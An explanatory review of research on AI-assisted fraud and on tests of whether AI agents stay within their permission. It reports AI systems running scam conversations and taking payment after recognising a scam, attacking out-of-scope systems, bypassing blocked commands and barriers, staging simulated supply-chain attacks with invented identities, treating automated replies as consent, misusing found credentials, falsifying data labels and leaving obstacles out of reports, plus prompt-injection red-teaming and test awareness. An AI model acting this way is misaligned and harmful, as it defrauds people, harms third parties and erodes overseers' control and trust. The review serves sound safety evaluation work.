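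Stein estimated the stakes by matching each tool to an occupation and using an official US rating of how much that occupation's decisions matter. Most action tools were medium-stakes, but tools for financial transactions were a fast-growing exception. This method rates the job rather than the action, so an accountant's agent would get the same score for correcting a typing error as for emptying an account. General-purpose tools are even harder to rate, because an agent that controls a browser can do almost anything its user can do online.

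AISI, where Stein works, had earlier applied a similar method to finance alone. It sorted more than 1,000 public tool programs into five levels, from reading trusted data to acting without restriction. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new programs let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring cryptocurrency, instead of only reading or analysing data. AISI did not verify that the programs could do what their publishers claimed. The listings also don't show how much money users let their agents access.

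## Experiments on what AI adds to fraud

Few researchers have directly measured what AI adds to fraud, which requires running the same deception with and without AI. Most have tested a single part of fraud, such as the advice a chatbot gives an offender or the sound of a cloned voice.

The two most detailed studies seem to disagree. In one, language models gave would-be fraudsters little useful help, while in the other, an AI was better than people at winning strangers' trust.

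### Advice for offenders

In the first study, researchers at AISI asked 14 language models to help with romance scams, identity theft and CEO fraud, in which the offender poses as a chief executive to get money or information from an employee. Their paper, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), divided each crime into six stages: planning, researching targets, creating false identities, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and expanding the operation. The researchers sent one request and one follow-up at each stage, so a full conversation contained 12 requests. They stated a criminal purpose in some conversations and hid it in others. Specialists from law enforcement and government checked that the requests were realistic.

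The team collected 20,088 responses. Another model, GPT-4.1, gave each one two scores from 1 to 6, one for how useful it is for an attack and one for how far it goes beyond what a web search would provide.

| Score | Usefulness for an attack | Share | Information provided | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or basic search results | 67.5% |
| 3 | Draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
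| 4–6 | Ready to use, or a working tool | 5.6% | Detailed guidance or better | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that text models offer relatively minimal uplift to offenders who make little effort to get round the safeguards.

The low scores reflect refusals as well as lack of knowledge. Two of the 14 models were "uncensored" versions of public models, which other developers had retrained to remove the safeguards. Their responses were ready to use 22.5% of the time, four times the overall rate. Greater ability probably does not explain the difference, because one of the two has only 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anyone can download such a model, and 22.5% is the more relevant figure for an offender who does.

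The share of usable responses is also a poor guide to the share of offenders who would get help. A fraudster can ask again, and he can use one good script on thousands of people. On the other hand, GPT-4.1 may have given some high scores by mistake. Its agreement with human experts on usefulness was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.85 between the experts. Only 5.6% of responses scored highly, so even a low rate of such mistakes could inflate that figure substantially.

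A bigger problem is that nobody attempted the same tasks with a search engine alone. The experts judged for themselves what a search would find. The study therefore measures how good the models' answers were, but gives only indirect evidence of how much more they would help a criminal than a search would.

### Conversation as labour

In the second study, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside "romance-baiting" operations in Southeast Asia. Romance-baiting is their name for "pig butchering" investment fraud. Of the interviewees, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

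The insiders described three stages. In the "hook", workers message large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or sceptical. In the "line", they build trust over weeks or months. In the "sinker", senior staff take over and persuade the victim to invest. Gressel and colleagues mapped the jobs in one division in Myanmar and found that 87% of its roughly 300 workers worked on the first two stages. That percentage may differ elsewhere, but 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs between stages.

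Most of the work in those two stages is scripted text conversation. One trafficked worker said he and his colleagues "just had to copy and paste", though they also received training in manipulation. A language model could plausibly do much of this work.

Syndicates already use AI, mainly to help their workers. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, typically to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies. A few described trials in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once. None reported an operation that had automated the whole fraud, or even the whole trust-building stage. The insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

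The researchers found many of these people through charities and survivor networks, so they are not a random sample of scam workers. But they are much better placed than victims to know whether an operation uses AI.

### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. They told 22 volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer spent a week messaging two partners on WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other was someone from the lead author's university with six hours of training. Both partners followed plans based on real scammers' playbooks.

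On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

With so few people, chance could explain the gap in compliance. How likely that is depends on how many volunteers installed both apps. A gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The result on trust is firmer because a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

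The two requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped improve. It had introduced this story two days earlier, so installing the app may have seemed like a favour to a friend. These differences may account for some of the 28-point gap. The researchers could have ruled this out by having both partners make the same request.

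The human partners were not professional fraudsters either. Real scam workers have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas, which could make them more persuasive. But the volunteers seem to have liked the AI because it was so attentive, and scam workers, who handle dozens of conversations at once, would probably be even less attentive than the human partners were.

The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, so the trial does not show how many people an AI could draw into a conversation. Most people presumably ignore a stranger's first message.

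### Information and replaced labour

The two studies are compatible because they tested different uses of AI. Mai and colleagues measured the information a model gives an offender, whereas Gressel and colleagues used a model to replace the person who talks to the victim. A syndicate with its own playbooks and trainers gains little from a chatbot's advice on how to run a romance scam, but it could gain a great deal from software that does the work of 87% of its staff.

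Safeguards can also make a model nearly useless for advising criminals but leave it effective at carrying out the fraud itself. A model can recognise and refuse a request for help with identity theft, but a request to ask someone warmly about her day looks innocent, and most of a romance-baiting conversation consists of such messages. Commercial models from three companies denied being AI every time Gressel and colleagues tested them in the scammer's role.

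Current commercial models differ in whether they will accept that job. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, gave ten of them the role of a seller who offers free furniture online and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In the real scam, the furniture never arrives. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. The same model played both buyer and seller in each conversation, and 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%) ended with the buyer paying.

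xAI's Grok refused to play the seller in all 120 of its conversations. Moonshot's Kimi got the buyer to pay in 99 of its 120. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but it usually changed the terms so that the buyer would pay only on delivery, a protection that refusal counts don't measure.

The 61% depends on the four types of buyer that Squire wrote, so it is not an estimate of how many real people would pay. Three of the types needed little or no reassurance before paying. The fourth wanted evidence of the seller's identity, and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scheme.

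A payment also doesn't always show that a model knowingly committed fraud, because a delivery fee can be legitimate and Squire's instructions never called the scheme a scam. But in 133 conversations, the model acting as seller identified the scheme as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and still took the money. This is good evidence that several hosted models will carry on a fraudster's conversations for him.

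### Which victims are worth pursuing

Cheap conversation can change who gets targeted as well as how many people do. A fraudster can weigh up a potential victim with a simple formula:

expected gain = chance of success × loss − cost per target

Suppose one target in 100 pays, and having a human worker talk to each target costs $200. Pursuing someone who could lose $50,000 then gives the fraudster an expected gain of $300 (1% × $50,000 − $200), but pursuing someone who could lose $5,000 gives an expected loss of $150 (1% × $5,000 − $200). If AI cuts the cost of the conversation to $10, the second person becomes worth pursuing too, with an expected gain of $40.

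The last column of the table assumes that the AI is only half as persuasive as the human worker. All the numbers are invented.

| Possible loss | Human worker, $200 per target, 1% succeed | AI, $10 per target, 1% succeed | AI, $10 per target, 0.5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $300 | $490 | $240 |
| $20,000 | $0 | $190 | $90 |
| $5,000 | −$150 | $40 | $15 |
| $500 | −$195 | −$5 | −$7.50 |

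Fraud by a human worker is profitable only if the target has more than $20,000 to lose. The threshold is $1,000 for the equally persuasive AI and $2,000 for the weaker one. AI can therefore expose poorer people to fraud even if it is worse than a human at deceiving them. In this example, a syndicate with only the weaker AI would do best to keep human workers for the richest targets and use AI for everyone else.

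The interviews support the first half of this argument. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they dropped people with little money early, to save effort for more promising targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) applies similar reasoning to attacks on software. Breaking into a program with 10,000 users is cheaper than breaking into one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times cheaper, so attackers concentrate on popular programs. If AI makes the work cheap enough, obscure programs become worth attacking too.

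There is less evidence on how far costs have fallen. Squire paid at most $18 for 1,200 conversations, or 1.5 cents each, covering both the buyer's and the seller's sides. But her typical successful scam took only three turns. Romance-baiting takes weeks, and the model must process a summary of the relationship and the latest messages each time it replies. That helps explain why insiders in 2024 and 2025 could still describe trafficked labour as cheaper. Prices for a given level of AI ability have been falling, so their comparison may already be out of date.

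Syndicates also have costs besides conversation. Insiders said that a social media profile backed by identity documents cost $70 to $100, and syndicates must also launder what they steal. Their most skilled staff handle the final stage of the scam, and their time may be too valuable to spend on someone with $1,000. Unless AI takes over that stage too, these costs will keep the threshold higher than the example suggests.

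The formula also explains why fraudsters dislike decoys, fake victims who waste their time. In a simulation in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), scammers paid for every turn of a conversation and lost money once somewhat more than 55% of their targets were decoys. As each turn gets cheaper, it takes more decoys to make fraud unprofitable.

### Phishing emails to older people

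For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve (11%) clicked a link in at least one email. Given the sample size, the true rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%.

Each person received up to three emails, so the success rate per email was lower, at 12 out of 268, or about 4%. One person who clicked was an 85-year-old retired doctor who had recently avoided losing money in a real scam only because his bank declined the payment.

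The trial does not measure uplift, because Heiding and Lermen did not send human-written emails to a comparison group. If 11% of recipients had also fallen for those, AI would only have saved the fraudster time spent writing. Clicking a link is also only the first step towards losing money, since most phishing requires the victim to enter a password or card number on the page that opens.

The volunteers knew they were in a study of emails, which Heiding and Lermen think may have made them more cautious. It could also have made some of them less cautious, if they assumed that an odd message was part of the study and therefore safe.

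Heiding and Lermen expect AI to help phishers mainly by making their work cheaper. AI can write thousands of versions of an email, which makes them harder for filters to recognise. It can also translate them into languages the offender doesn't speak, but Heiding and Lermen's trial didn't test either of these advantages.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning lets an offender imitate a specific person's voice, which otherwise takes a skilled impressionist. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same voice, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. They seldom said yes when the clips came from two different people with similar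 voices, so they were not saying yes to every pair.

Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Three earlier studies, which used less advanced cloning, reported accuracy between 70% and 80%. The lower accuracy suggests that clones have become more convincing, though the studies also differed in other ways.

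The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer ones. A victim on a real call hears more of the voice and can ask questions. But these listeners knew that some voices were artificial and had nothing to distract them, whereas a parent who hears a daughter crying has little reason to suspect that the voice is artificial.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played listeners the opening lines of scam calls instead of neutral sentences. The 22 listeners correctly identified whether the voice was human or AI in only 37.5% of the clips. The team concluded that the listeners had almost no ability to tell the voices apart, but guessing would give a score of about 50%. A score so far below 50% suggests that the clips misled them, perhaps because the human speakers were reading a script and sounded artificial. The study used only two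 human speakers and two AI voices, so the result may reflect those four voices more than scam calls in general. The AI voices were also generic, not clones of real people.

None of these listeners knew the speakers personally. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* points out that a clone may be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well. Cloning may therefore work better for impersonating a distant colleague than a grandson, though fear and a bad phone line could reduce the difference.

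### Real donations

The best comparison between AI and professional persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by AISI, the University of Oxford and others. The researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus each. Each person then had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional fundraiser, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards, they could donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children.

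Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the neutral conversation, more than three times the 6.6 pence that the fundraisers added. The experiment had nearly 2,900 participants and money at stake, so it is much firmer evidence than the app test. But giving part of an unexpected pound to a well-known charity is very different from sending one's savings to a stranger.

When the researchers offered people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on how much they gave. A short-lived effect would still be enough for a scam that needs only one payment. The lack of a lasting effect matters more in romance-baiting, where the offender must keep the victim's trust for months, but he can do so by continuing to talk to the victim.

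AI's advantage may also shrink when it has to pass for a person. In the same project's experiments on political opinions, AI wrote about 290 words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it did no better than champion debaters they had coached. They did not repeat this test with donations. A scammer's AI would probably need similar limits, since an instant 300-word reply would look suspicious in a romantic chat. Gressel and colleagues' agent wrote short messages and waited before sending them, so its success, if it was not chance, must have come from something other than the amount of text it wrote.

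The political experiments are also a reason for concern, because participants were largely unable to tell a persuader's accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, so a fraudster, who relies mostly on false claims, would lose little persuasiveness by making them.

### Harmless substitutes for theft

For ethical reasons, none of these researchers tried to defraud anyone of their savings. The table shows what they measured instead, and whether they compared AI with anything else.

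| Study | What the target gave up | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues | Nothing, as there was no target | Experts' estimate of what a web search would find |
| Gressel and colleagues | The effort of installing an app | Trained people |
| Squire | Simulated money | None without AI |
| Heiding and Lermen | A click on a link | None without AI |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Part of a £1 bonus | Professional fundraisers |

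*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a similar compromise for scam phone calls. The researchers gave participants made-up confidential information and had an AI caller try to get it from them. People probably guard an invented secret less carefully than their own bank details.

Testing with harmless requests probably overstates how dangerous AI is in absolute terms. Most people would install an app for a friend more readily than they would invest $50,000 on his advice, so the 46% does not predict how many would lose money. The gap between AI and people could persist at higher stakes, but a cautious investor might insist on a video call, which a text-only agent cannot make. Syndicates can partly get around this with brief video calls in which, according to insiders, a worker uses face-swapping software.

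The choice of participants may bias the results the other way. Syndicates look for people who are lonely, responsive and trusting, and drop the rest. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers came mainly from a university community and were probably harder to deceive than the people a syndicate would choose.

Apart from the studies of voices and phone calls, these experiments used only text. Mai and colleagues acknowledge that much reported AI fraud involves synthetic images and video, which their tests could not cover. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes plans to test image and video generation, along with agents that might commit crimes without supervision.

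Most of the models are also old by the standards of late 2026. The newest in Mai and colleagues' study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gressel and colleagues used older ones. Better models would not necessarily give offenders more advice, because Mai and colleagues found no clear tendency for larger or newer models to score higher, and safeguards seemed to matter more. Keeping up a friendly conversation for a week depends more on memory and fluency, which have improved, and is less likely to trigger safeguards. The week-long trial's results are therefore more likely than those on criminal advice to understate what current models can do.

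## Tests of whether agents stay within their permission

Researchers can test for unauthorised actions more fully than for fraud, because an agent can carry out a whole attack in a simulation without hurting anyone. They also know how many tests they ran, so they can calculate a failure rate, which nobody can do from users' posts about deleted files.

A test of this kind has four parts: a task, a limit on how the agent may complete it, tools that let the agent break the limit, and a rule for scoring the result. Suppose a tester tells an agent to book a flight for no more than $500 when the cheapest costs $620, and gives it a company card that can cover the higher price. The agent fails if it books the flight and passes if it reports that nothing fits the budget. If the card had a $500 cap, the test would show only that the agent couldn't overspend.

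The limit may be stated, like the $500, or implied. AISI looks for breaches of both kinds when it checks for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), an agent cheats if it tries to complete its task by going outside the permitted scope or by doing something the instructions explicitly forbid. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests.

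### A task with a planted shortcut

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave agents the same incentive to exceed their permission. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the abilities and risks of OpenAI's most capable model and was published with it in September, reports the results.

The agent receives one of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark from that incident, and has to break into a particular program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI has also planted a weakness in the surrounding systems. In one version, a flaw in the service that supplies Python packages lets an ordinary user become an administrator, open confidential test files and steal the flag. Exploiting this flaw takes about as much work as solving an easier ExploitGym problem. The agent is not authorised to attack the service, and it fails the test if it mounts a substantial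 attack on it, even after many legitimate attempts have failed.

With both models set to reason for as long as possible, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted weakness in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra captured the flag legitimately in only 1.3% of runs, so it almost always went without the flag rather than take the shortcut. OpenAI ran this test without its usual cybersecurity safeguards and chose the problems for their difficulty, so the 55.4% can't be used to estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaves for ordinary customers.

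### Who wants the forbidden action

Tests of agents fall into three designs, depending on whether the user, an outsider or nobody at all wants the harm.

If the user wants the harmful action, the test measures whether the agent refuses. Squire's furniture scam, described in the previous section, is a test of this kind. OpenAI runs similar tests using difficult conversations taken from its products. In these tests the model can act through connected services, and OpenAI scores its actions as well as its final reply.

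To test whether outsiders can make an agent cause harm, testers plant instructions in text the agent will read. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 such attacks on OpenAI's models, with instructions to steal or destroy data, compromise a system or make unauthorised payments. Given 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers had an estimated 27.0% chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against Astra. If the attempts were independent and all scenarios equally difficult, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. Even at that rate, an attacker who can plant text on thousands of pages would succeed fairly often.

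In OpenAI's own test of planted text, the attack success rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, compared with a threefold drop in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI's test uses its automated attacker, GPT-Red, and the company also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra to resist attacks. So Gray Swan's result is probably the better guide to how Astra would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

In the remaining design, nobody wants the harm, and the agent oversteps while pursuing a legitimate task. The planted shortcut is one example. In another, OpenAI tested four models in simulated office software, including email, messaging and sales tools. The instructions were ambiguous, the files had similar names or purposes, and the permissions were complicated. Every task had a safe route to completion, so an agent could not get a perfect score by refusing to do anything.

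These designs can give the same agent very different scores. A perfectly obedient agent would do badly on tests where a user asks for help with fraud, but well on tests of whether it exceeds its instructions. Averaging the two into a single "agent safety" score would hide this difference.

### OpenAI's comparison of two models

The table shows five tests in which OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test with a denied command, a second model has just blocked the agent from running a command that the second model classified as unsafe. The message board contains instructions to disclose private information, promise favours or approve illicit access. The office-work figures are for agents given OpenAI's default instructions on when to ask the user for confirmation.

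| Test | What counts as failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted shortcut | Attacking a system outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Denied command | Retrying the command or bypassing the check | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings and access errors | Looking for a way round the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Message board | Following the posted instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office work | Any of seven kinds of unintended outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |

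Astra did better in all five. OpenAI built the denied-command and access-error tests after it finished training Astra, so they can't have been part of its training. OpenAI also says it did not train Astra on imitations of the planted shortcut, though it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

Most of the barriers in the access test were low-stakes, which makes the 19% failure rate less alarming. In the office test, Astra's remaining failures were mostly unauthorised transactions, which occurred in 4.3% of the relevant runs, and data leaks, which occurred in 4.5%. It never destroyed anything. Such transactions and leaks could cause an intermediate harm if the agent had access to a company's accounts.

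### AISI's simulated supply-chain attack

AISI got the opposite ranking from its own test. It based the test on real supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people install. AISI published the results on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*.

The agent receives a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and it looks to the agent as if someone left internet access on by accident. The internet access is simulated. Whenever the agent uses a tool, other language models make up the response, including replies from software developers who do not exist. AISI ran the test with Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block this kind of activity, switched off.

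In AISI's tests, Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, an older model, never completed one, though it was given a smaller set of tests. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it (Eastern Eye, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*).

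Differences in skill could explain part of the gap between the models, since a weaker model might attempt attacks just as often but fail to complete them. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the other two models.

Astra's training may also have generalised unevenly. A model that OpenAI has penalised for cheating could learn not to tamper with test equipment but still tamper with strangers' software. OpenAI itself warns that a zero in the planted-shortcut test is limited evidence about other tasks.

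### Ambiguous permission

A scoring rule needs a clear limit on what agents may do, and a prompt can easily leave one out, as happened in AISI's July incident. The prompt listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but OpenAI notes that it did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet.

The later simulation measured how much such an omission matters. When the prompt did not mention whether the internet was in scope, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in two of 500, or 0.4%. (These counts come from OpenAI's system card, published more than three weeks before AISI's 29.2%. It is not clear why the two rates differ so much, though AISI may have added scenarios or counted different runs.)

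Clearer instructions prevented almost all the attacks in this simulation. Only two failures occurred under the clearer prompt, so the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.4%.

In the other 60 runs, nobody had told Astra to stay off the internet. That is a fair reason not to count downloading a tool as a violation, but a weak one when an agent invents a person to slip malicious code into someone else's project. Astra can't have overlooked the issue either, because it considered the scope of its task in every run of a set chosen as likely to produce such behaviour.

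The explicit version of the prompt tests whether an agent obeys a rule it was given, while the vague version tests whether it infers a limit that any competent employee would infer. The vague version is probably closer to ordinary use, because few people who use an agent at work will write a careful statement of scope.

### Simulated users

Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. OpenAI reports that Astra asked 81% of the time and went ahead after receiving only automated messages 27% of the time.

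A real user might have said no, and to that extent the test exaggerates the danger of an agent with an attentive supervisor. It could also penalise a model for asking when asking would have prevented the harm. But many people leave an agent to work alone, and some will answer its questions with no more care than went into the replies from AISI's software. The reply also could not have authorised an attack on somebody else's software.

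A better test would vary the user's reply between a clear refusal and a vague answer. If Astra stopped after every clear refusal but carried on after vague answers, its developer could reduce the risk by making it treat vague answers as refusals. Carrying on after a clear refusal would be a much more serious problem.

### Models that recognise a test

Help Net Security reports that AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure would be weak evidence of how it would behave towards real people.

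That defence has a weakness, because a model that treats anything simulated as open to attack can do real harm when it mistakes a real system for a simulated one. AISI points out that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers incorrectly stated that parts of their environment were simulated and then took out-of-scope actions.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model fail less often. An agent that suspects a trap may behave well only because it expects someone to check, which would make Astra's zero in the planted-shortcut test less reassuring. Whether awareness lowers or raises the failure rate could depend on whether the test looks like an exam or a game. This might explain some of the disagreement between OpenAI's results and AISI's, but nobody has shown that it does.

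Researchers usually look for signs that a model is aware of being tested in its written reasoning, a method that would miss any case where the model recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, partly because Apollo had only three days for testing.

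Making a test more realistic is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where the agent was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Poor results on staying within scope can stop a model's release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but announced in late September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also gave users less accurate accounts of the work it had done.

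In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued with a task without asking the user, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work was finished. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles.

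The access test shows this trade-off. A missing password and a temporary network fault both stop the work, but a useful agent should try to get around only the network fault. An agent rewarded in training for finishing tasks may learn to try to get around every barrier.

OpenAI's models have not improved steadily on this measure. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks, which is consistent with AISI's ranking of the two. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6, but GPT-6.1 Astra then did worse than GPT-6 Astra. Press reports of the decision contain no failure rates, so outsiders can't judge how much worse it did or what standard OpenAI requires.

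OpenAI said it would look for the root cause, keep the same base model for later versions and use training that rewards the right behaviour (Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found this model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. The model also showed more signs of recognising tests, so a similar score is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

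### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a test that no model could recognise would miss most rare failures. If an agent breaks its limits with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent oversteps its permission in one of every 10,000 sessions, the chance that it never does so in 1,000 test sessions is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If customers start a million sessions a day, the agent will overstep about 100 times a day.

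The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean result. By convention, researchers rule out any rate that would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million sessions at that rate |
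|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The last column gives an upper limit, so the true number could be zero. But to show that an agent oversteps no more than once in a million sessions, a developer would need three million runs without any overstepping, and few tests of agents are nearly that large.

One of Apollo's experiments on Astra shows why large samples are useful and why relying on the rule is risky. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

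Apollo then ran a version whose prompt explained the harm inaccurate labels would do, and Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. By the rule of three, its failure rate there is probably below 0.015%. The rate without the explanation was at least 11 times higher. A test with no failures therefore limits the likely failure rate only under the conditions tested, and a small change in the prompt can matter more than thousands of extra runs.

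The rule also assumes that the scoring detects every failure. If the grader detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the runs are independent, which they were not in AISI's July incident.

### From test rates to everyday rates

Tests such as the planted shortcut concentrate on situations that seldom arise, so their failure rates need adjusting before they can predict anything about daily use:

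failures = sessions × share of sessions with the temptation × failure rate when tempted

In the access test, Astra looked for a way round 19% of the barriers. At that rate, if one session in 1,000 involved a similar barrier, Astra would look for a way round about 190 times in a million sessions. The one in 1,000 is invented, and developers rarely publish the real figure.

OpenAI avoided the problem by replaying ordinary work. It took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new one. A language model simulated the tools. Another program flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or uploading credentials to an unapproved service.

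Astra received 34 of these flags (0.063%, or about one task in 1,600) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons. With only 5,000 tasks, the same rates would have produced about three flags for Astra and seven for GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that chance could easily explain.

In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra looked through the settings of a running service, found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages as if it were that service. Nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted Astra to take the key. The task wasn't designed to tempt Astra, so this case is better evidence about ordinary work than the hacking tests are.

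At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 flags. The rate in public use may differ, because OpenAI's customers use the agent differently from its engineers and the simulation was imperfect. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to pick the original from two transcripts, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, whereas indistinguishable transcripts would give 50%. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded all tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

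The flags may favour Astra. The program that assigned them judged the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from failures the program missed. People could help estimate how much by comparing a sample of both models' actions without seeing the reasoning.

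## Experiments on emotional dependence, over-reliance and loss of skill

Usage records do not show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. A randomised trial can settle this because chance decides who gets which treatment, but only if the researchers randomise how much people use the chatbot. In the best-known trial of chatbot use, the researchers let participants decide how much to talk.

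### The trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended) and a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice), which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

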